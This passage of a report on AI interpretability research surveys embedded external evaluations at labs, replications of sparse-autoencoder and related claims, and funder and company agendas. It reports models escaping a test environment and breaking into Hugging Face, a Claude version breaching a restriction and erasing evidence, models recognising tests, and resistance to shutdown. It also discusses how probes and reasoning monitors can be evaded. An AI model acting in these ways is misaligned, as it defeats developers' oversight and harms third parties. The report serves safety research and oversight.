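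Findings on open models sometimes carry over to closed ones. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers used an open model to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. But carry-over is least certain for abilities that appear first in the newest closed models, and some risks depend on both the model and how a lab uses it.

One such case came to light in the summer of 2026. During internal testing, OpenAI models escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Studying an open model wouldn't have caught it either. An investigator needed OpenAI's own models, logs and monitoring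 systems.

### The first outsiders inside labs

Embedded assessments are an attempt to give outsiders that kind of access. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR carried out the first at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about.

METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

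After these assessments, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would check whether it followed its stated safety practices. Charnock and colleagues describe this as a commitment to an ongoing arrangement. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the idea in general terms.

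OpenAI soon set conditions for outside assessors. On 22 September it published four areas for them to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, under one of these principles, OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors published them.

### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz quotes most of the terms for Apollo, Goodfire and METR. Apollo and Transluce published their own accounts.

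| Assessor | Length | What it may inspect | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with six staff | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training checkpoints, data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for redactions |
| Goodfire | Not established | Model internals, using Goodfire's own platform | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
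| METR | Not established | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |

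Apollo Research is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

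Transluce's staff will assess the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and similar problems. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment, though OpenAI will provide computing, devices and a workspace. In 2025 OpenAI said it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that the amount never depended on the results.

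OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets further access, and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information from the report. Transluce otherwise has editorial control and can list the requests OpenAI refused. These terms improve on the contracts OpenAI described in 2025, which required assessors to get its approval before publishing.

Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it. The 2025 contracts already treated outputs from unreleased models as confidential. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so the findings could lead OpenAI to fix a problem. But other researchers won't learn about the findings, and they can't study an internal-only model themselves.

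Goodfire, a company financed by investors, is the only one of the four whose assigned role is interpretability. It will study what happens inside models during training, and OpenAI's researchers will use the results to improve safety. Most of what Goodfire learns may stay inside OpenAI, but it has said it will publish some findings as the work progresses. These could include new methods that outsiders can try on open models.

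### Criticism of the programme

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Von Arx thinks such conversations matter because employees can point out what assessors have missed.

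Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him, called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz agrees that the programme doesn't fulfil the promise, but thinks OpenAI deserves credit for choosing credible assessors when nobody forced it to. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

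The terms also fall short of what Charnock and colleagues recommended in September. They wanted continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and the same access as employees who do similar work. They also said a lab should have to give a specific reason for refusing a request. Transluce's six weeks are better understood as a trial. Transluce intends to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

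By early December Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about what Apollo could examine. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had planned, and objected to Apollo raising the matter during negotiations. Nightingale said the access was too limited to answer the questions Apollo had set out to investigate. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the original terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

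It isn't yet clear who is right about the scope, and the talks were continuing when the dispute became public. But both sides seem to accept that OpenAI decides how much Apollo sees.

### Can donors buy access?

Donors can pay for the people who do an assessment. If each researcher costs $200,000 a year including overheads, six people for four months cost $400,000, which is less than many of Open Philanthropy's interpretability grants. Transluce gets most of its money from donors, so it can afford to turn down money from OpenAI and has one less reason to soften its conclusions.

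OpenAI has to approve Transluce's staff before admitting them, and no donor can make it do so or show them another model. A larger grant would not have settled Apollo's dispute either. At most, outside funding gives assessors some bargaining power. OpenAI has argued that hosting groups such as Apollo makes government-led oversight less necessary, so a public complaint from Apollo weakens that argument. An organisation that can survive without OpenAI's fees is freer to complain publicly or leave.

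Donors have sometimes gained access less directly, by supporting researchers whom labs wanted to work with, as in the activation oracles project. This can be very productive, but it depends on the lab liking the project, so it is a poor way to investigate something the lab would prefer not to examine.

Laws could require labs to admit outsiders, which grants can't do. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law under which large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, and a European code of practice that requires its signatories to use independent evaluators. How much such rules would help interpretability research would depend on the access they require, because a lab could hire an auditor and still refuse to let it inspect the model's activations.

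## Replications: who tests the interpretability claims that labs make

Outsiders can't check what a lab reports about a private model, but they can often test the same method on an open-weight one. Some have repeated a lab's experiment, and others have added a control or comparison that the original lacked. The studies with these additions have produced less favorable results for the labs' methods.

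Neel Nanda's early replication of Anthropic's first autoencoder results, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), confirmed that the method produced readable features. It didn't settle whether the network itself had learned those features, or whether they were useful.

### Random networks and random features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), at the University of Bristol, tested whether autoencoders score as well on networks that have learned nothing as on trained ones. If they do, the scores can't show that an autoencoder has found what a trained network learned. The paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, was first released as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters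 and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated each feature.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control where each word got a new random representation every time it appeared. Much of the score therefore seems to reflect patterns in the text itself. For example, a feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned what the word means.

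Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while features from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Anthropic had run a similar comparison on its one-layer model in 2023 and found a clear difference. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in small models, so their result limits the scope of Anthropic's finding more than it contradicts it.

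Adam Karvonen and Can Rager led *SAEBench* (2025), an attempt at better measures, under the supervision of Nanda and Sam Marks. It compared more than 200 autoencoders on eight tests. One test measures "absorption", in which a general feature such as "starts with S" fails to respond to "snake" because a more specific snake feature responds instead. Autoencoders that scored better on sparsity and reconstruction didn't reliably do better on the more practical tests.

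Some of the newer measures have the same weakness as the old ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues at HSE University and other institutions began *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) with artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. They measured reconstruction by variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average activation. In the more realistic of two versions, all four autoencoder designs scored 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%.

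They then trained autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values on real language models. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.72.

However, the version that came closest to normal autoencoders in reconstruction and interpretability wasn't very random. Each feature's direction could move as long as its similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations rarely have a similarity above 0.1. The experiment therefore shows that an autoencoder can do well on these tests when its features only roughly match real ones, but it doesn't show that normal autoencoders learn nothing.

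This kind of check is cheap. Each autoencoder took about 12 hours on one processor. Testing three designs in four versions at five levels of sparsity requires 60 autoencoders per layer, which costs about $1,440 at $2 per processor-hour.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

A method may find real features and still be less useful than something simpler. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma models, taken from the labels of Google's Gemma Scope features. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with any rating of 0 scored 0.

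| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering method introduced in the same paper | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.165 |

Autoencoders also did badly at detecting concepts, scoring 0.695 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the score rose to 0.917, close to the best method's 0.942. Poor feature labels explain much of the failure at detection, but choosing features this way didn't improve steering.

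Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), of the Technical University of Denmark, dispute the steering result in *Steering LLMs?*. They used labelled data to select and name features more carefully, and scored close to LoRA. That is a large improvement, but LoRA itself scored well below prompting. Using labelled data also gives up part of the method's appeal, which was finding concepts without it.

Autoencoders were no more successful at improving probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni, then at MIT, and colleagues including Nanda, covered 113 datasets and focused on conditions where autoencoders seemed likely to help, such as very few examples or wrong labels. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from a set that included autoencoder-based probes gave no consistent improvement over choosing from ordinary probes alone.

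In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published negative results on autoencoders. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, while probes built from a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts. DeepMind said it would give autoencoder research a lower priority, though it released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

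### Attribution graphs, introspection and neurons

Attribution graphs have held up better. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research jointly published their work applying the method to open-weight models. Anthropic's Dallas example also worked in a small Gemma model. Because Anthropic took part, this was more a collaboration than an independent check.

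Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the graph describes a substitute model trained to imitate the original, which may produce the same outputs by a different mechanism. Replacing the Texas features with California ones is a good test because the original model's answer could have contradicted the graph, but the replaced features still belong to the substitute.

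Anthropic's introspection result has also partly held up. In 2025 Jack Lindsey added the direction for a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best models named the concept about 20% of the time. Ely Hahami and colleagues got a similar rate from Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, but its performance collapsed on closely related tasks, such as picking the concept from a list. It could judge the strength of the injection with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% by guessing. The model seems to have some access to its own state, but much less than the naming result alone would suggest.

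Goodfire's claim that neurons are interpretable is newer, and inneratom-ai has partly tested it. Evidence from Anthropic's fellows supports the claim but came too soon to be a reply to it. In a post, testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks and puzzles whose rules the model must learn from the prompt. testingthewaters also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

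### Natural language autoencoders

Several methods that describe activations in words have done badly compared with reading the prompt. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested Patchscopes and LatentQA, which came before natural language autoencoders. On questions such as which currency a country uses, LatentQA was right 64% of the time with a Llama model's activations, and the same Llama model was right equally often when it read the text.

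Li and colleagues then taught a model made-up facts about made-up people. Neither method could recover any of those facts from the model's activations. When the researchers instead taught the facts to the model that writes the descriptions, it reported them even though the model under study didn't know them. A description can therefore come from the knowledge of the model writing it.

A team in the MATS training programme repeated Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. The team used Anthropic's released code on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with a fifth of the data. Its version explained 70% of the variance in activations, compared with 75% for Anthropic's, so the basic result held.

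The team then changed the Claude-written summaries used in the first stage of training. When every summary ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, later training removed the demand in fewer than 100 steps. False summaries did more lasting damage. An autoencoder trained on them still explained 68% of the variance, but only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible. The normal version wasn't much better, at 7.6%, down from 21% before the reconstruction training.

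One reason may be that a few correct details are enough for good reconstruction. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the part about the end of the text explained 67% of the variance. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate (64% of its claims about themes were correct), so the worst results may be specific to small models. But it explained less of the variance (61%), so reconstruction is a poor guide to whether the summaries are accurate.

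This supports Šekrst and Geld's main argument that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while explaining it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that nothing in the training requires a description to rule out other explanations. Anthropic's evidence that Claude recognises tests also leaves another explanation open. Steering and more realistic prompts changed the results as expected, but the same changes would have occurred if the activations represented an artificial-looking prompt rather than a belief about being tested.

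Anthropic has funded some of the most careful tests of natural language autoencoders. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing, an Anthropic Fellow and an Anthropic employee, asked Qwen3-8B to guess facts about an essay's writer, such as their native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with descriptions of its activations than with the text itself. This is evidence that the descriptions can add something, at least for a small model. Claude Opus 4.8, however, did much better from the text alone.

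Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training could make the descriptions less useful. For example, the descriptions became more accurate about when a book was written early in training, then less accurate, while reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding accurate claims throughout training made the descriptions vague, so the researchers added that reward only briefly at the end.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a harder test. They looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and changed the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the inputs to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. An AI agent then had to predict from the conversation whether such a change would affect the behaviour. In some trials, it could also use natural language autoencoders, activation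 oracles or sparse autoencoders on the model.

None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions. Changing the agent to GPT-5.5 or Gemini made no difference, and neither did a night of automated attempts to find better instructions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The test excluded steering and other interventions, however, and the same tools had helped find deliberately trained flaws in models during auditing games. One of the tools Karvonen tested, activation oracles, was his own invention.

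### Who paid for the checks

The table leaves out purely conceptual criticism and credits each study to whoever paid its researchers or supported their work.

| Check | Researchers' base | Known or probable payer |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda's 2023 replication | Google DeepMind | Google |
| Heap and colleagues | University of Bristol | Not established |
| *SAEBench* | Several, including lab employees | Labs and Neuronpedia's donors, in part |
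| Korznikov and colleagues | HSE University and others | Not established |
| Wu and colleagues | Stanford and Atticus Geiger's research group | Open Philanthropy, in part |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Technical University of Denmark | Not established |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* | MIT and Google DeepMind | Google, in part |
| DeepMind's negative results | Google DeepMind | Google |
| Joint work on attribution graphs | Three companies and two nonprofits | The companies and the nonprofits' donors |
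| Hahami's introspection test | Outside Anthropic | Not established |
| inneratom-ai's neuron tests | Unknown | Not established |
| Li and colleagues | Northeastern, Harvard and Boston University | Mainly the US National Science Foundation |
| MATS team's replication | MATS | MATS's donors |
| Bazzani and Mossing | Anthropic and its fellowship | Anthropic |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Anthropic and its fellowship | Anthropic |

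Companies paid for at least part of seven of the 15 checks, donors for at least part of four, and government for one. Two checks had both company and donor money. The funding for the other five isn't established, though three of them came from universities and may have relied on ordinary research budgets.

These numbers can't establish the share of checks that donors fund. The sample is hand-picked and favours famous methods and surprising results. Even if it were random, four out of 15 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 8% to 55%. The sample does show that labs sometimes publish evidence against their own methods, but not how often they find such evidence and keep it private.

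### Should donors pay for more of them?

A lab that sells safety, or a startup that sells interpretability, has little to gain from showing that its method doesn't work. Academics also gain little from confirming someone else's result, because journals and employers tend to reward new ideas. A donor can fund a replication whatever the result. If each researcher costs $200,000 a year, two people could work on a replication for six months for $200,000, plus a small amount for computing.

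DeepMind and Anthropic have published some of the results most damaging to interpretability claims, because a lab that uses a method to monitor its own models loses a great deal if the method fails unnoticed. Universities have also done several of the best checks without any known AI safety grant. Donors would therefore add most where a lab has a commercial reason to believe a claim and academics have little reason to test it. Goodfire's claims about neurons may be an example.

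Claims in the documents that labs publish with new models are harder to check. According to Bazzani and Mossing, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that had broken through a security restriction and then removed the evidence. The resulting descriptions of the model's activations presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Outsiders can't inspect those activations, but they could measure how often the method gives the same description of innocent clean-ups in open models. That would at least show how seriously to take the description.

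Donor funding wouldn't make such checks fully independent. Most of the studies in the table used models that companies had released, and several used Claude to judge the results. Even Transluce, which is turning down OpenAI's money, will depend on OpenAI for computing. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The foundation is a large shareholder in OpenAI.

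Some donors have similar conflicts, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, who have invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy still supported Wu and colleagues, who found that a method Anthropic had promoted performed poorly. Its grant for Christopher Potts, a co-author, came three months after the paper appeared. But poor steering scores were unlikely to affect Anthropic's share price. Evidence that a safety claim about a new Claude model was wrong might affect it, and would be a better test of a donor's independence.

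## Published agendas compared: what funders asked for and what companies study

Philanthropy could have mattered by funding research on questions that companies ignored. Donors and companies have both published what they want from interpretability, so their plans can be compared with each other and with the companies' papers. The plans overlap a good deal, partly because the same people helped write them.

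### Three calls for proposals

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy offered up to $1 million over two years for alignment research on deep learning. Anyone could apply, including people in industry. Interpretability was one of the four topics. Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic that year, wrote that part of the call, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published for Open Philanthropy as *Interpretability*.

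Olah worried most about failures that nobody would think to test for. Programmers catch such problems in ordinary software by reading the code, and he wanted auditors to be able to read neural networks the same way. He asked for projects that translated a network's weights into understandable algorithms, worked on standard networks and might eventually explain a whole model. He preferred a rigorous account of a small part to a loose account of everything. The largest circuit anyone had explained by then contained about 50,000 weights, and GPT-3 had 3.5 million times as many.

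He also listed questions of particular interest for safety, including whether a model was deliberately deceiving its users. He suggested two definitions of such deception. In the weaker one, a model makes a statement that it internally represents as false. In the stronger one, it also represents a listener whom it is trying to convince.

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients of $14.5 million, six of them for interpretability. If all 24 had received equal shares, those six would have received $3.6 million in total, about half the value of the eleven grants that Open Philanthropy labelled as interpretability. The six included David Bau, whose Northeastern grant followed seven months later, in November 2022, and Monte MacDiarmid, who later worked on Anthropic's auditing game.

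By 2025 Open Philanthropy was asking for more proof of usefulness. Seven of the 21 areas in that year's call were about making models more transparent, and it was most eager to fund practical uses of interpretability. Applicants had to compare their techniques with the best ones that didn't use a model's internals, according to the detailed guidance, which Coefficient Giving now hosts. Anyone proposing a new way to find features had to name the weakness of sparse autoencoders that it would address. Open Philanthropy also welcomed research into why existing methods fail. It set a high bar for one area, the design of new, more transparent types of model.

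Schmidt Sciences issued the narrowest call in 2026, offering $300,000 to $1 million per project. The call covered detecting deception, steering models towards the truth and applying these methods. Its basic definition of deception, a contradiction between what a model says and what it internally represents as true, is close to Olah's weaker definition from 2021. Successful tools would have to outperform methods that don't need the model's weights. The call excluded general auditing methods, AI for science and new types of sparse autoencoder unless researchers tested the autoencoders on deception. Schmidt Sciences also planned a competition in which one team would try to detect deception without knowing in advance what form it took, according to its programme page.

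### What companies say they want

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei imagined a "brain scan" that would find most of a model's problems before release, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But Amodei expected a reliable diagnostic tool for very advanced AI to take five to ten years, so the 2027 goal looks more like an ambition than a forecast. Anthropic had found 30 million features in a medium-sized model that might contain a billion or more concepts.

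A much simpler tool, a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, helped Anthropic test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Anthropic's existing tests had found no misaligned behaviour because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted the vector for that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the steering vector.

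This audit is the main example in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which set out the interpretability team's new approach in December 2025. The team now starts with a safety problem, finds a measurable task to serve as a proxy for it, and tries the simplest method first. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but usually for about two weeks before they look for a task that would test their findings. The team regretted spending much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately without knowing how much accuracy was needed. It still considered full reverse-engineering a reasonable bet, as one of several.

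OpenAI took the more ambitious approach. For *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), its researchers trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections. One model learned to close quoted text in code with the matching quotation mark. It detected the opening mark, classified it as single or double, and copied the type to the end of the text. The few connections involved could do the task on their own, and the model failed at it when the researchers deleted them.

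OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* says that weight-sparse models are so expensive to train and run that the company is unlikely ever to use the method to train frontier models directly. Earlier that year, Open Philanthropy had set a high bar for funding much this kind of project. In this case, a company was more willing than the largest donor to fund a speculative idea.

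Goodfire's two main plans are to use interpretability to control what models learn during training, which it calls "intentional design", and to extract scientific knowledge from models that outperform human experts. As examples of the second, it cites the Alzheimer's biomarkers and earlier work in which Tom McGrath and others found new chess concepts inside AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster. None of the three donor calls asked for scientific discoveries, so the second plan reflects possible customers and the founders' own interests more than donors' requests.

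### What companies publish

Published papers give some idea of whether companies follow these plans. The table below sorts 33 technical publications from January 2025 to November 2026 by the aim of their main experiment, not by the company's general reason for doing interpretability.

"Detecting deception" includes work on hidden goals, misleading reasoning and models' ability to recognize tests. "Product reliability" covers mistakes, unwanted traits and misuse. "Science" means discoveries about something other than AI, and "general understanding" covers everything else, including new methods. The sample excludes agendas and papers led by outsiders, and counts each informal research update once, based on its first article.

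| Aim | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Goodfire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting deception | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| General understanding | 11 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 20 |
| Product reliability | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Science | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **14** | **4** | **2** | **13** | **33** |

Anthropic's one paper on deception describes its auditing game, and its two on reliability cover persona vectors and probes for misuse. Of the other 11, two cover different aspects of attribution graphs, and there is one each on natural language autoencoders, introspection, attention, comparing models, and the thoughts Claude can report. The remaining four are the *Circuits Updates* for July and September 2025 and May and June 2026. The papers on attribution graphs, attention and comparing models appear in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

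Google DeepMind's four are its negative results on autoencoders, its Gemini probes, Gemma Scope 2 and a study of why models resist being shut down, which counts as work on deception. OpenAI's two are the sparse models and a study of how easily monitors can use a model's written reasoning. OpenAI treats reading a model's reasoning as a form of interpretability, though it isn't in the strict sense.

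Goodfire's deception papers study models that recognise when they are being tested and models that write out reasoning for show. Its reliability papers are about reducing hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact) and predicting what a model will learn from its training data. The science papers are on Alzheimer's disease and new materials. The remaining seven are *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* and papers on single neurons, memorisation, arithmetic, the geometry of features, the assumptions behind autoencoders, and why larger models learn more.

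General understanding accounts for 61% of the sample. Some classifications are debatable, especially that of the paper on natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic also used to study whether Claude recognises tests. But moving that paper to deception and dropping the four updates would still leave general understanding with 15 of the remaining 29 items. The result is also consistent with how Goodfire labelled its own five papers from May and June 2026, three as fundamental research and two as applied.

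The sample isn't random, and 27 of the 33 publications come from Anthropic and Goodfire, so the results are weak evidence about Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A count of papers also misses work that labs use in products but never publish. Still, this sample gives little support to the claim that companies leave basic questions to donors. Schmidt Sciences may have added more by concentrating on deception, where the companies published much less.

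### Should developers train models using interpretability?

Goodfire's plan for intentional design has revived an old worry that a model trained to satisfy a probe may learn to fool it.

Suppose a probe reads only the first of two numbers in a model's activations. Honest answers give (0, 0) and lies give (2, 0), so the probe detects every lie. Developers then reward the model whenever the first number is low. The model might stop lying, or it might start representing lies as (0, 2). Both changes earn the same reward, but after the second, the probe can no longer detect lies.

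Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, raised the problem in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, his response to the 2021 call. He didn't know whether interpretability could ever withstand this kind of pressure. He still considered it extremely useful, because it could give a warning before a model learned to hide its thinking and because many ways of using it in training would create less pressure.

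McGrath accepts that simple versions of the idea fail. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, he describes a model learning mathematics from text written in pirate slang. If developers block the part of each training update that corresponds to the slang, the model learns the slang another way. He says other algorithms can select between the mathematics and the slang, and that Goodfire avoids methods that work against what training teaches.

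Goodfire's main evidence comes from its work on hallucinations. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's method uses a probe to steer the model as it runs and to provide rewards during training. The reward probe reads a copy of the original model whose weights are frozen, so the model in training can't earn a reward by rearranging its own activations. It might still learn to write falsehoods that the probe can't detect from the frozen copy. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell by half and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model.

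Critics doubt that this solves the general problem. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter argues that choosing which parts of an update to apply would be safe only if developers could interpret every part, because otherwise the pressure would move into the parts they don't understand.

The result on hallucinations is encouraging, but hallucinations are an easier case than deception because people can check many factual claims without the probe. Suppose a probe detects 90 of a model's 100 deceptions before training and only nine afterward. The model may now deceive people ten times, with the probe still detecting 90%, or it may still deceive them 100 times, with the probe detecting 9%. Without another way to detect deception, developers can't tell whether training made the model less deceptive.

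McGrath suggests using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing. Tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, could guide training, while slower ones, such as activation oracles, could test the finished model. This would help most if the tools failed for different reasons. But he acknowledges many current methods share assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how independent the tests can be. He also says all such solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them to train a frontier model.

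The dispute doesn't divide donors from companies. Amodei wants to use interpretability to test models, and his company has invested in Goodfire. Schmidt Sciences lists training against monitors among the promising ways to reduce deception. A donor could usefully fund independent attempts to make Goodfire's method fail, especially on models with a hidden goal that researchers already know about, because they can then check whether the goal is gone or just harder to detect.

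### Why the plans overlap

Shared beliefs among researchers explain much of the overlap. Olah wrote Open Philanthropy's first interpretability call while helping to build Anthropic, and later gave Amodei feedback on his essay. McGrath and Martin Wattenberg, whose Harvard research Open Philanthropy has funded, also gave Amodei feedback. In his own essay, McGrath thanks Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy grantees Bau and Christopher Potts for their comments. People from most of these organisations worked on the research agenda by Sharkey and colleagues.

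Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals asked for ways to separate the mixed concepts inside neurons and to compare one model with the next. Anthropic later worked on both, but Olah already cared about these questions, so the overlap is poor evidence that a donor influenced the company. Open Philanthropy's money may have persuaded academics to study the same questions, which is probably a more important kind of influence.

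Companies also influenced donors. In 2025, Open Philanthropy asked for comparisons with simpler methods, citing research in which steering with autoencoder features reduced bias no better than prompting. Google DeepMind published its own negative results on autoencoders while the call was still open, so the team had probably begun its experiments before it could have read the call. The team attributed its change of approach mainly to its own disappointing results and also cited more capable models.

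Commercial need better explains work on hallucinations, misuse and scientific discovery. Customers will pay for a more accurate model or a possible drug target, and Google has reason to want a cheap way to monitor Gemini. Interest in deception is harder to attribute, because a company that uses AI agents to write its own code needs to know if they are misleading it, even if its staff have no interest in the longer-term risks that concern donors.

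That need has become more urgent because monitors rely heavily on the reasoning that models write before they act. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining helps models solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text can also make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI expects both trends to make more intelligent models harder to monitor.

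Tests of new models support the same conclusion. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Labs therefore have a growing reason to look for deception in activations, whatever donors ask for.

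However, interpretability may not be a substitute for written reasoning. In May, UK AISI had warned that models' internal representations might also become impossible for people to understand as AI develops. Donors and labs both have reason to find out whether this is happening, but a lab that relies on probes to reassure customers may be less eager to publish the answer.

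## Displacement: did grants add research or replace company money?

When donors and companies want similar research, a grant may pay for work that a company would have funded anyway. The grant can then appear successful even though it adds much less research to the field than it paid for.

### A simple model

Crowding out happens when one source of funding reduces what other sources spend on the same work. Donors more often talk about funging, in which a grant frees another funder's money to go elsewhere. The displaced share is the fraction of the grant that such reductions cancel:

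Net added research = grant × (1 − displaced share)

Suppose a foundation gives a university $1 million, which pays for four interpretability researchers for a year at $250,000 each, including computing. Without the grant, an AI company would have hired two of them to do similar work at the same cost. If the company leaves those two jobs unfilled, the displaced share is 50% and the grant adds $500,000 of research. If it hires two equally good people from outside interpretability, the displaced share is zero.

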